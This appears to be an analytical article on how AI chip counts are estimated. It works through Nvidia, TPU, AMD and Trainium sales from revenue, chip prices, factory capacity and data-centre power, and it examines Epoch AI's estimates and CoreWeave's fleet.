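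The next step is to split the revenue by chip. Nvidia said its new Blackwell chips brought in $11.0 billion, all of it in the last quarter of the year. China accounted for about 13% of revenue, and Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so the H20's estimated share is about $12.9 billion. The remaining $75.2 billion goes to the H100 and the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The prices below are the middle values that Epoch uses.

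| Model | Revenue | Average price | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.2 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 1.00 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell (B200) | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 0.30 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.1 billion | | about 4.0 million | | about 3.6 million |

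The H20 accounts for a quarter of the chips but about 4% of the computing speed, while Blackwell accounts for 7% of the chips and about 21% of the speed. For calendar 2024, Epoch AI estimated the same figure of 2.67 million H100s and H200s. The match is expected because the price and most of the split come from Epoch.

Epoch estimates that an H100 or H200 sold for $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. Revenue of $75.2 billion works out to 3.0 million chips at the low price and 2.35 million at the high price, so the uncertainty in price alone changes the estimate by more than 600,000 chips.

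### What Nvidia receives for an H100

Nvidia publishes no price list for its main AI chips. Reported prices for an H100 range from about $20,000 to $57,500, largely because they describe different transactions. The top figure came from Dell's website. The Next Platform, a trade publication on data centre computing, pointed out that this was what Dell received, and that it is very hard to work out what Nvidia charged Dell.

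Other reported prices may be for chips or for whole servers. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that Nvidia sold a set of eight H100s for $195,000, or about $24,000 each, while a complete server cost about $34,000 per GPU. In March 2024, CNBC reported analysts' estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 without separating chips from servers. That September, the Financial Times cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $23,000 per chip after recent price cuts. Servers in public listings collected by Epoch cost about $35,000 per GPU, with no clear trend. Listed prices are a poor guide to the average because hyperscalers buy in bulk and don't pay list price.

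The H200 also makes it harder to estimate the number of chips sold, because Nvidia never reported its sales separately from the H100's. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. At $10 to $20 a gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia roughly $1,000. If Nvidia earns its usual gross margin of about 75% on that cost, the price rises by $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or $4,000. So the average price of the generation could have stayed level even while the H100 got cheaper.

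The best single piece of evidence on price is a remark by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In late 2025 he put sales of the Hopper generation outside China at 4 million chips and $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 a chip. Both numbers are round, and 4 million could stand for anything from 3.5 million to 4.5 million chips. Even if the $100 billion were exact, that range would give prices from $22,200 to $28,600.

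Epoch AI then tried to reproduce the $100 billion figure using Nvidia's accounts. It multiplied each quarter's compute revenue by Hopper's estimated share and got a total of about $126 billion. If Nvidia sold 4 million chips, that works out to $31,500 each. A price of $25,000 would imply about 5 million chips, which is too many to round to 4 million. Epoch concluded that the average price was probably nearer $30,000, which would mean about 4.2 million chips.

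Several things could account for the $26 billion gap, but none of them is big enough alone:

- **Server parts.** One article in 2023 put the servers that Nvidia itself packaged at 20% of its data centre revenue. If the parts around the GPUs add 38% to the price, as one cost breakdown suggests, they make up about 5.5% of revenue, or about $7 billion of the $126 billion.
- **Cheaper cards.** Epoch counts no sales of the L40, a lower-grade data centre GPU, so any L40 revenue ends up in the Hopper total. One analyst forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023.
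- **Software.** At 1% to 4% of revenue, this is worth $1 billion to $5 billion.

Together these explain between $10 billion and $15 billion. The rest is either Huang's loose rounding or revenue that Epoch should have assigned to older or newer chips. Rounding is more likely, because Nvidia's comments on the Hopper and Blackwell shares were fairly specific.

Huang's price only works with his own revenue figure. An analyst who divides the revenue in Nvidia's accounts by the $25,000 from Huang's remark gets 5 million Hopper chips, a quarter more than Huang said Nvidia had sold. Epoch therefore uses price ranges somewhat above those in the market reports. Its ranges are $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023, $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024 and $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025.

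### Racks, networking and Nvidia's calendar

Blackwell chips are harder to price separately from their servers than earlier chips were, because buyers mostly get them in a rack called the NVL72. The rack holds 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors and the switches that connect them. SemiAnalysis estimated the price of the first version at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU, while the bank HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Nvidia's compute revenue per GPU is lower than the rack price per GPU, since Nvidia books the switches as networking and other firms assemble many of the racks. Epoch AI estimates that revenue at $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, a range it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of $35,000 to $40,000.

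Estimating the price from production cost gives a lower figure. A B200 costs around $6,400 to make, and a gross margin of 75% to 80% would put its price at $25,600 to $32,000. Epoch reasonably gives this estimate less weight because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on that specific chip. Still, if the lower prices were right, the same revenue would mean Nvidia had sold many more Blackwells.

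Networking revenue is the easiest thing to leave in by mistake, and the resulting error is growing. Networking was 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in fiscal 2025. In the quarter to January 2026 it was $11.0 billion out of $62.3 billion, or about 18%, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia posts record $215 billion annual revenue in latest quarterly earnings report*. It reached 20% in the following quarter. Dividing all data centre revenue by a chip price would have overstated the number of chips by 13% in fiscal 2025 and by 25% in that last quarter. Much of the growth comes from the links inside the racks. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, attributed record networking revenue in late 2025 to the fabric that connects Blackwell GPUs.

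CPU revenue is a newer source of error. On Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress expected nearly $20 billion of it for the year. Some of those CPUs ship inside GPU racks, and a price per GPU based on rack prices already accounts for them. Revenue from CPUs sold on their own has to be subtracted before dividing by the price per GPU. Each $1 billion left in inflates the estimate by about 27,000 Blackwell GPUs.

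On the same call, Nvidia changed how it breaks down data centre revenue. It now divides the total by type of customer, into hyperscalers and everyone else, instead of by compute and networking. Kress gave the compute ($60 billion) and networking ($15 billion) figures aloud, "for your models". For the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion. If networking was still 20% of that, compute was about $86 billion. If networking was 15% or 25%, compute was about $91 billion or $81 billion. This adds an uncertainty of about 6% either way to a number that analysts used to read off a table.

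Customer categories don't help estimate the split by model either. Estimators still depend on remarks for that, such as one in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter. Outside forecasts of the mix change quickly. In April 2026, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* raised Blackwell's expected share of the year's high-end shipments from 61% to 71%. Prices are also about to change, because Nvidia has been absorbing higher component costs on existing orders and plans new prices for its next fiscal year.

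Nvidia's fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so it covers most of calendar 2024. Compute revenue grew 162% that year, so treating fiscal 2025 as calendar 2025 would cause a large error. Fiscal and calendar quarters don't line up either, so Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's chips evenly over its days and reassigns them to calendar quarters. This method places about 200,000 of the first 300,000 Blackwells in 2024. Because sales were still rising steeply, more chips than the method assumes probably reached customers in January, and the 2024 figure is probably a little high. The error no longer affects the running total one quarter later.

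Finally, a count of "Nvidia GPUs" can be much larger than a count of AI chips. The Next Platform estimated, in what it called a "wild guess", that only about a quarter of the GPUs Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2022 had high-bandwidth memory. The rest were cheaper cards for jobs such as video encoding. Leaving them out, as Epoch does, removes many units but little revenue or computing power.

### Google's TPUs, where the revenue is also an estimate

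Google doesn't report what it spends on TPUs. But it buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a manufacturable chip and places the orders with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes it. Broadcom's sales to Google are therefore Google's purchases. Broadcom reports "AI semiconductor" revenue, which covers custom chips for several customers as well as networking products, so two more steps come before the division:

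$20 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in fiscal 2025 × 65% for custom chips × 90% for Google ≈ $11.7 billion

Broadcom's managers gave the 65% figure for a single quarter on an earnings call, and Epoch AI assumes that it held for the whole year. Google's 90% share is less certain. For 2024, Epoch could subtract the $987 million that Meta, the other main customer, reported paying Broadcom, which left $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, it relied on analysts' estimates, including HSBC's forecast that Google's share would be 78% in 2026. That forecast suggests the share was higher in 2025, before other customers' chips had ramped up.

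Varying the custom-chip share from 65% to 70% and Google's share from 85% to 95% gives a range of $11.1 billion to $13.3 billion. Epoch also checked the result against Google's capex, which rose by about 75% in 2025. Increasing 2024 TPU spending by the same percentage gives $12 billion to $13 billion. This agreement is weak evidence, because capex includes buildings and Nvidia chips, and TPU purchases need not grow at the same rate. Other analysts' estimates of $11 billion to $13 billion are better support, though they start from the same Broadcom statements.

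The price is where TPUs really differ from Nvidia's chips. Very few people outside Google and Broadcom have seen it, so Epoch builds it up from the cost of production. It adds together four costs:

- the processor itself, from the price of a silicon wafer, the size of the chip and the fraction that come out working
- the high-bandwidth memory
- the advanced packaging that joins the two
- power delivery parts, the circuit board, assembly and testing

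Epoch then estimates the chip's price by dividing its production cost by one minus Broadcom's gross margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ 0.4 = $2,500. For the TPU v7, Epoch estimates a production cost between $4,600 and $5,500 and a median price of about $12,000.

Uncertainty about the margin affects the price estimate more than uncertainty about the cost, because price is cost divided by one minus the margin, which magnifies small changes in the margin. A v7 that costs $5,050 to make would sell for $10,100 at a 50% margin and about $14,400 at 65%, so the price at the top of Epoch's range is 43% higher than at the bottom. The evidence for the margin is a few hints. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins like the company's average, which was then around 75%. Broadcom's managers spoke of lower margins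 in 2025, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected a suggestion of 45% to 50% and implied a margin close to that of Broadcom's other chips, about 60% to 65%.

Outside estimates of the v7's price run from $8,000, from a semiconductor research firm, through $12,000 in The Information, a technology news site, to $13,000 from another analyst. For every $1 billion that Google spends on v7s:

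$1 billion ÷ $8,000 = 125,000 chips, or about 290,000 H100e

$1 billion ÷ $13,000 ≈ 77,000 chips, or about 180,000 H100e

The lower price, $8,000, looks doubtful because at Epoch's production cost it would leave Broadcom a margin of only 31% to 43%, below the range that Tan rejected. Either the v7 is much cheaper to make than Epoch estimates or the firm's price is too low. But the firm's estimates for three older TPUs were close to Epoch's, so this one deserves some weight.

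The dispute over the v7's price barely affects the 2025 total. Epoch estimates that Google had received only about 80,000 v7s by early November 2025, and repricing them at $8,000 raises the estimate of that year's TPU computing power by about 4%. The price matters far more for 2026, when Google moved to the v7 in volume, and could change the v7 count by around 60%.

Other assumptions also weaken in 2026. Until then, Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, so its payments to Broadcom covered all of them. Broadcom now also supplies TPUs for Anthropic, as complete racks. Epoch's cost model covers only the chip module, not networking. Applying it to rack sales requires first subtracting the revenue from the rest of the rack, as with Nvidia's racks, but there is less published evidence on what the other parts of a TPU rack cost.

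### Why the mix matters more than the total

A TPU generation can cost 50% more than its predecessor and be more than four times as fast. The table shows what Google would have received for the same $11.7 billion if it had spent it all on one TPU model, at Epoch's median prices.

| TPU | Price to Google | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 4.3 million | 0.20 | 0.9 million |
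| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.46 | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 0.93 | 2.6 million |
| v7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.33 | 2.3 million |

If Google spends the same amount on the v6e instead of its predecessor, the v5e, it gets a third fewer chips but three times the total computing power. So an estimator who knows exactly how much Google spent can still be far off if they are wrong about when production switched from the v5e to the v6e.

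In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its model of TPU production, which had assumed that generations overlap for several quarters, as Nvidia's do. Experts had told it that TPU production follows more of a one-chip-at-a-time pattern, with quick changes from one generation to the next. Epoch moved the v5e's production earlier, ended it by the close of 2024 and made the v6e dominant from the first quarter of 2025. It also cut its assumed Broadcom margins slightly, which lowers the price per chip. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the revised model has 5.28% more TPUs than the old one, costing 2.73% more in total, and 36% more computing power. The average TPU in the estimate therefore has about 29% more computing power than before (1.36 / 1.053).

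The estimate of Google's TPU computing power rose by more than a third because outside experts described the production schedule differently, although no company had disclosed anything new. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of the TPU mix relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts. The main public clue is Google's product announcements, since Google tends to announce a TPU as production ramps up. These show when production of a generation started, but not how fast it replaced the previous one.

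Nvidia's product mix is a smaller problem because the company comments on it nearly every quarter, but it still affects the estimates. At the prices in the first table, a dollar spent on Blackwell bought nearly twice the rated speed of a dollar spent on H100s. Moving $5 billion of the year's revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would have reduced the number of chips by about 40,000 and raised total computing power by about 160,000 H100e.

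A dollar also buys much more computing power from Broadcom than from Nvidia. The $4,100 Google pays for a v6e covers Broadcom's costs and margin but not Google's own design work, while Nvidia's price covers all costs, including design, plus a 75% margin. As a result, $1 billion of v6e purchases represents about 226,000 H100e, and $1 billion of Blackwell sales about 68,000. A $1 billion error in Google's share of Broadcom's revenue therefore changes the estimated world total as much as a $3.3 billion error in Nvidia's revenue.

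### AMD and Amazon

AMD reports a single data centre figure that combines its Instinct AI chips with its EPYC server processors, and it seldom gives the split. Epoch AI relies on two remarks, that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that the MI300 series passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. It has nothing as firm for 2025, and estimates that Instinct made up 25% to 40% of AMD's $3.24 billion in data centre revenue from April to June, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. The MI300X, then AMD's main AI chip, sold for between $10,000 and $15,000, with Microsoft reportedly paying about $10,000. If AMD had sold no other Instinct chips that quarter, it would have sold between about 53,000 and 130,000. For the following quarter, Epoch gives Instinct's share as 35% to 50% in one place and 40% to 53% in another, which suggests that the evidence constrains it only loosely.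 This has little effect on the world total, because AMD's chips that quarter came to less than a tenth of Nvidia's in H100e.

Estimators have almost no revenue data for working out how many Trainium chips Amazon has. Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the chips, and the outside companies that help, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from them than Broadcom earns from TPUs. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip costs Amazon about $4,000, but there is no reported revenue to divide by that cost. Estimators instead rely on Amazon's statements and evidence from its data centres.

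### What the intervals cover

The Monte Carlo step combines all these ranges into one interval. The interval is wider when the estimator has to infer more of the inputs, as these examples from the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales data show.

| Chip and quarter | Median | 90% interval | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, October–December 2024 | 681,000 | 580,000–797,000 | 1.4 |
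| H20, October–December 2024 | 325,000 | 251,000–424,000 | 1.7 |
| TPU v6e, October–December 2024 | 173,000 | 118,000–242,000 | 2.1 |
| AMD MI325X, April–June 2025 | 27,000 | 16,000–44,000 | 2.7 |
| TPU v7, July–September 2025 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 3.3 |

The TPU v7 has the widest interval because production had only just begun, so its share of the mix was nearly a guess. The estimated price widens the interval further.

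These intervals reflect only the uncertainty that the estimator included in the model. If the range assumed for an input is in the wrong place, the intervals won't show it, and the error will repeat from quarter to quarter. For example, if the assumed price of an H100 is 10% too high for 2024, the chip estimates for all four quarters will be about 9% too low, and so will the yearly total. An analyst who treats the quarters as independent will report a yearly total that looks more precise than it is.

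Epoch AI found a mistake of this sort in its own work. Its Nvidia code had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than Epoch intended, which lowered the estimated number of chips sold. Epoch says that fixing the bug produced more H100s and H200s than Nvidia appeared to have disclosed. Epoch then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the total almost back to where it had been before the fix. That was a sensible use of the best evidence available, but Nvidia's disclosed count is now one of the model's inputs, so the model's later agreement with that count is weak evidence that the prices are right.

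## From factory capacity, electric power and buildings to chips

Estimates based on revenue need a check that does not depend on revenue. Analysts can work forwards from the factories that make chip parts, whose capacity is limited and partly known, or backwards from the buildings and electricity that chips need once sold. Neither method requires the price of a chip, but both require other figures that companies mostly keep private.

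### The three inputs that limit output

An AI chip starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. TSMC prints dozens of identical processors on each wafer and cuts them apart into dies. Wafers used for processors are called logic wafers, to distinguish them from memory wafers. The dies then go to a packaging plant, which mounts them next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Almost all high-end AI chips depend on TSMC's version of this process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). An H100 package has one processor die and six places for memory. In the 80-gigabyte version, five of those places hold 16-gigabyte stacks and the sixth holds a blank, according to SemiAnalysis.

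AI chip output is limited by the scarcest of three inputs, advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory and logic wafers, and the scarcest one keeps changing. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 98% of the capacity of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next. By the last quarter of 2025 they used 84% of it, but 97% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (March 2026), Chiam, Xie and Wang argued that logic wafers had become the main limit. Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's newest TPUs all use N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which smartphone makers had previously dominated. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

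An estimator therefore has to know which input is scarce. In 2025 the four designers used only about 10% of the world's advanced logic capacity, so an upper limit on the number of AI chips based on that capacity alone could have been ten times too high. They used about 87% of CoWoS capacity, so a limit based on CoWoS would have been within about 15% of the true number.

### From one wafer to a number of H100s

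The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres. Epoch treats the outer 3 millimetres of a wafer as unusable, which leaves a disc 294 millimetres wide. Dividing its area by the area of a die gives 83, but square-cornered dies fit badly on a round disc. A standard correction for the pieces lost at the edge brings the number down to 60:

π × 147² ÷ 814 − π × 294 ÷ √(2 × 814) ≈ 83 − 23 = 60 dies per wafer

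Some of these dies don't work. The fraction that pass testing is the yield, which Epoch puts at 50% to 85% for advanced processes, with large dies at the lower end. Packaging then ruins another 1% to 5%. With a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 97%:

60 × 0.70 × 0.97 ≈ 41 finished H100s per wafer

The 2.67 million H100s and H200s from the revenue calculation for Nvidia's fiscal 2025 would have needed about 65,000 wafers at this rate. Epoch estimates that TSMC shipped about 1.5 million wafers of that class in 2024, so Nvidia's main product would have taken only about 4% of them.

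Yield is the main weakness in this estimate. The low ends of both ranges give 28 chips per wafer and the high ends give 50, so an estimate of chip output could be off by a third even if the number of wafers Nvidia ordered were known exactly. Nvidia also sells H100s with some of the processor's cores switched off, which lets it use dies with small defects and makes the useful yield harder for outsiders to estimate.

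Timing is another source of error. Epoch assumes that a chip is sold ten weeks after its logic wafer is finished, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. It therefore assigns about 77% of the wafers used in one quarter's chips to the previous quarter. SemiAnalysis counts from an even earlier point, wafer starts, when the silicon enters the factory. Quarterly additions of AI computing capacity have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so placing output one quarter too early or too late misstates it by about 25%.

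A factory-based count also includes chips that nobody has bought. Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Earlier that year, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s after the United States restricted their export. Epoch estimates from the H20's production cost that this sum represents 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same range, which supports Epoch's cost estimate. Together, the two stocks contain about 1.3 million chips that did not count as sales.

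### What SemiAnalysis publishes and what it sells

SemiAnalysis compares actual shipments with wafer starts, bookings at packaging plants and memory makers' production plans. It treats a gap between potential output and shipments as a sign of a shortage somewhere. Its chip model also covers the machines that attach dies to packages and the contract manufacturers that build racks.

Only subscribers get the wafer counts by chip and quarter, dies per wafer, yields, and memory prices by supplier and customer. Outsiders have to use wide ranges for these quantities, as in the H100 example.

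This can make published results hard to check. Chiam and colleagues estimated that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 437,000 smartphone wafers for 2026 to AI chips, those 109,000 wafers would make about 0.7 million Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPU v7s. That is about 6 Rubins or 14 TPUs per wafer. A Rubin GPU has two main dies. If each is about the size of the H100's, a wafer holds 30 pairs, and Epoch's range of yields would leave 15 to 25 working GPUs. SemiAnalysis's figure of about 6 is less than half the low end of that range. Part of the gap may come from the processors and networking chips in a Rubin rack, which also use N3 wafers. But Chiam and colleagues don't give the die size or yield they used, so readers can't tell whether those chips explain the gap.

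### Epoch's calculation in the other direction

Epoch has no access to factory orders, so its component model starts from its revenue-based estimates of chips sold and works out the parts they must have needed. It moves each quarter's chips back by the manufacturing lag and adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not sold. It then applies the wafer formula in reverse:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

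A similar formula gives CoWoS wafers. Epoch measures memory in dollars, by multiplying each chip's gigabytes by a price per gigabyte.

The last step is to compare these needs with total supply. Epoch estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's reported revenue from each process by an assumed wafer price. TSMC's 3-nanometre revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $8.01 billion, which at $20,000 a wafer gives about 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000. Epoch's figures exceeded SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, by 4% to 13%, perhaps because the true price was above $20,000. For packaging, Epoch interpolates between analysts' year-end estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity, which were 35,000 to 40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later.

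This comparison can reveal an underestimate of chip production but not an overestimate. If the four designers had made over about 15% more chips in 2025 than Epoch estimates, they would have needed more packaging capacity than TSMC had. If they had made fewer, the leftover capacity could have been idle or gone to other customers. TSMC's capacity limit is also approximate, because it can send packaging work to outside firms such as ASE and Amkor. Epoch's figures for the four designers' share of advanced logic output differ slightly, at about 12% in the summary on its website and about 10% in its methodology.

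Other analysts' wafer estimates provide a better test, because they can come from the supply chain instead of from chip revenue. For 2024, JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers, and Epoch's calculation gives 187,000. This is good evidence for Epoch's Nvidia count, unless JP Morgan also worked back from Nvidia's sales. The two sources differ much more on Google. JP Morgan's estimates for Broadcom are 70,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024 and 96,000 in 2025, while Epoch's for Google's TPUs are 51,000 and 81,000. JP Morgan may be including chips that Broadcom makes for other customers, such as Meta. But the revenue method is also weakest on TPUs, so Epoch may have undercounted them in 2024. For 2025, Global Semi Research's estimate of about 80,000 wafers for Google is close to Epoch's.

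### Estimating a building's power from outside

AI data centres are hard to hide because they produce so much heat. To find and measure them, Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. A warehouse of the same size has none of these. The company name linked to a site often comes from a news story or a permit.

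Cooling equipment gives the estimate of power, since nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it predicts a unit's capacity from the type of equipment, the number and width of its fans and the floor space it covers. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

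IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove.

An image of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates the towers' capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

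Few sites can be estimated that accurately. Going by product specifications, the true capacity could be between half and twice the prediction of Epoch's cooling model. Where Epoch had another estimate to compare with, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch had tuned the model on some of the same data, though, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Epoch guesses that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the type of equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for the building, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

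Permits fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US data centres normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup than that. For OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had figures from six sources, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and settled on 147 megawatts.

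SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* is a larger commercial version of this work that tracks more than 5,000 facilities. Its analysts also use property records, freedom-of-information requests for data on power use, and software to read the satellite images. They then compare the power capacity of each company's buildings with the power its estimated chip purchases would need, combining the factory and site methods. Clients can see which companies have bought more chips than they can power, but no one else can check the figures.

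In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that analysts can hardly determine the number of chips, their type or their power use from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* responds that images are still useful for checking construction and for broad estimates of capacity. At xAI's Colossus, for example, cooling equipment suggested 200 to 500 megawatts, and the expected capacity was 300 megawatts. This example seems to support both sides, because analysts can use a range that wide to catch a false claim about a site's size but not to produce a useful count of its chips.

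### CoreWeave, from megawatts to chips

Estimates of a company's chip count are much better when the company discloses its own power. CoreWeave disclosed both its power and, for three years, its number of GPUs, so outsiders can work out how much power each GPU needs.

| End of year | GPUs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 megawatts |
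| 2025 | not disclosed | 850 megawatts |

During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts. Epoch AI divides one by the other:

290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 = 1,472 watts per added GPU

Nearly all the new GPUs were H100s and H200s, which are rated at 700 watts each. The rest of the power goes to the CPUs, memory, fans and networking that support each GPU. Epoch can check the result against hardware specifications. An H100 server is rated at 1,275 watts per GPU, and adding 14% for other computing equipment brings that to 1,454 watts.

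This agreement also shows that CoreWeave reports IT power rather than the power of the whole site, which the company's figures don't specify. If the 1,472 watts included cooling and the site used 1.4 times its IT power, only about 1,050 watts would be left for computing, less than the server needs by itself.

A few newer chips could account for the remaining 18-watt difference. According to The Next Platform's *CoreWeave’s 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds*, the fleet already included some GB200s, Nvidia's first Blackwell systems, at the end of 2024, while Epoch assumes it had none. If 5,000 of the added GPUs were Blackwells, at the 2,080 watts Epoch allows for each, the others would have needed 1,456 watts each.

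For 2025, CoreWeave disclosed its power every quarter but not its GPUs. It added 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts, 490 in all. Epoch turns these into chips in three steps:

1. It assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's customers outside China as a whole, and installed them after a lag. The lag is a full quarter early in the year and about five weeks by the end.
2. It gives each model its own power: 1,472 watts for an H100 or H200, 2,080 for a B200 and 2,258 for a B300, a later Blackwell.
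3. It divides each quarter's new megawatts among the models and works out the number of each.

This gives about 247,000 new GPUs, averaging 1,984 watts each. With the earlier chips, the total at the end of 2025 is about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. Epoch then adds chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed, for a total of about 520,000 owned. Epoch writes that 79,000 GPUs were uninstalled, but the two totals differ by only 23,000, so the 79,000 is probably in H100e.

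### Whether the CoreWeave interval is too narrow

Epoch's 90% interval for the fleet is 758,000 to 805,000 H100e, about 3% either side of the central estimate and far narrower than its intervals for Nvidia's sales. The simulation varies Nvidia's sales of each chip, the lag and the power of Blackwell systems. But it always assumes that CoreWeave buys the same mix of chips as the average customer, which no disclosure confirms.

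Epoch's result implies that about a quarter of the GPUs CoreWeave installed in 2025 were H100s or H200s. The table shows how the total would change if that share were different, assuming an average of 2,150 watts and 2.53 H100e per Blackwell.

| GPUs added in 2025 | Fleet at the end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's mix | 497,000 | 781,000 |
| Blackwells only | 478,000 | 826,000 |
| Half Blackwells, half H100s and H200s | 521,000 | 727,000 |

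The number of GPUs changes by less than 5%, because a fleet with more Blackwells has fewer chips but each draws more power. The H100e total changes more, and under both alternatives it falls outside Epoch's interval. CoreWeave was offering GB200 racks by February 2025 and said on its earnings call for the fourth quarter of 2025 that it had deployed more than 50,000 Blackwells, so a mix with more Blackwells than average is quite plausible.

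CoreWeave may also not have had chips in all 850 megawatts. It added 260 megawatts in the last three months of the year. If a third of that still had no chips on 31 December, the fleet had about 40,000 fewer GPUs than Epoch estimates.

Epoch offers two checks, and neither has much bearing on these doubts. In the first, it multiplies the estimated fleet by rental prices of $2 an hour for an H100 and $3 for a Blackwell, assumes customers use the chips 80% of the time, and gets $4.93 billion of revenue for 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. But the 250,000 GPUs that CoreWeave had already disclosed account for about $3.5 billion of the estimate:

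250,000 × 8,760 hours × $2 × 0.8 ≈ $3.5 billion

The GPUs installed in the last quarter add only about $0.3 billion to estimated revenue, because on average they earned rent for half the quarter. Removing a third of them would lower the estimate by about $0.1 billion, which is too little to notice when the prices and the 80% are guesses.

The second check uses the Abilene campus, where Epoch estimates 510,000 H100e on 590 megawatts of IT power in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100e, fairly close to 781,000. The match is partly luck. Abilene runs Blackwells, and at Epoch's figure of 2,080 watts per B200, its 590 megawatts would hold about 718,000 H100e, 40% more than Epoch's estimate. Either part of the campus was still empty or its chips use more power than Epoch allows for. If CoreWeave's 2025 additions had the same H100e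 per megawatt as Abilene, its fleet would be only about 673,000 H100e.

A range of about 670,000 to 830,000 H100e would cover all these cases. It is more than three times as wide as Epoch's interval, but still narrow compared with the ranges that spending data give for most companies.

### IT power, announced power and unknown chips

Outside a case like CoreWeave's, analysts often have to start from a number of megawatts in a press release, without knowing what the number covers. A site's total power is usually 20% to 50% higher than its IT power, according to Epoch AI. Where no better evidence exists, Epoch assumes a ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else. Suppose an announcement mentions 100 megawatts, the true ratio is 1.4 and the building holds B200s:

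100 megawatts ÷ 2,080 watts ≈ 48,000 chips, if the figure is IT power

100 megawatts ÷ 1.4 ÷ 2,080 watts ≈ 34,000 chips, if the figure covers the whole site

Data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so an estimate based on a utility's records of electricity consumption will be too low unless the analyst corrects for this.

Using announced capacity causes bigger errors. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had more than 850 megawatts of active power and contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts. An analyst who divided the contracted figure by the power of a B200 would get about 1.5 million chips, three times as many as CoreWeave was running.

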